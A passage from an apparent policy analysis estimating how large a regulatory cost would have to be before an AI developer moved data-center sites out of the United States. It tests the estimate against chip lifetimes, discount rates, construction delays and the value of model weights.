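The total of $24 billion is four times the middle case for a new site. A rule would have to cost the developer about $2.9 billion a year, a third of the site's running cost, before closing the old site made sense. The developer would more likely keep it for other work than close it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a government can regulate and inspect a company more easily once the company has sunk capital into the country.

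However, new sites soon make up most of a fast-growing developer's capacity. OpenAI's computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If a developer growing at that rate put every new site abroad, those sites would hold about two thirds of its capacity a year after the first one opened. A government that waited for evidence of a move would be too late to influence those sites.

### How far the range could shift

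Regulation's share of yearly cost depends on how long the chips last. If they last seven years, Epoch AI's yearly figure falls to $7 billion and the middle case rises from 8% to 10% of it. If they last three, the yearly cost is $13 billion and the middle case is about 5%. The 100 compliance staff would account for 1.4% of the yearly cost if the chips last seven years and 0.8% if they last three.

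Impatience affects both sides of the condition. A developer that discounts the future at 12% a year, because it expects the race to be decided soon, loses almost 11% of a site's value for each year of delay. It would react more strongly to a slow American permit, but it would also be less willing to wait for a foreign site. It would be less likely to leave a working American site, and it would build its next site wherever the chips could run first.

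The scaling from 100 MW is harder to check. If building a gigawatt site abroad instead of in America added six months more delay than the model implies, the regulatory cost needed to move it would rise by about $3 billion, to roughly $9 billion in the middle case. Large foreign projects have tended to run late, which makes an error in this direction more likely. The middle case would fall to $3.7 billion if Trump's tax never became law.

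The value of the model weights could change the result most. If a theft cost a developer $200 billion instead of $50 billion, two extra percentage points of risk would add $4 billion in expected losses, and the middle case would be about $9 billion, all else equal. Companies that expect their models to become far more valuable should need a larger regulatory cost to push them to a less secure country. They would need a much smaller one to move to a country that could protect the weights as well as the United States does.
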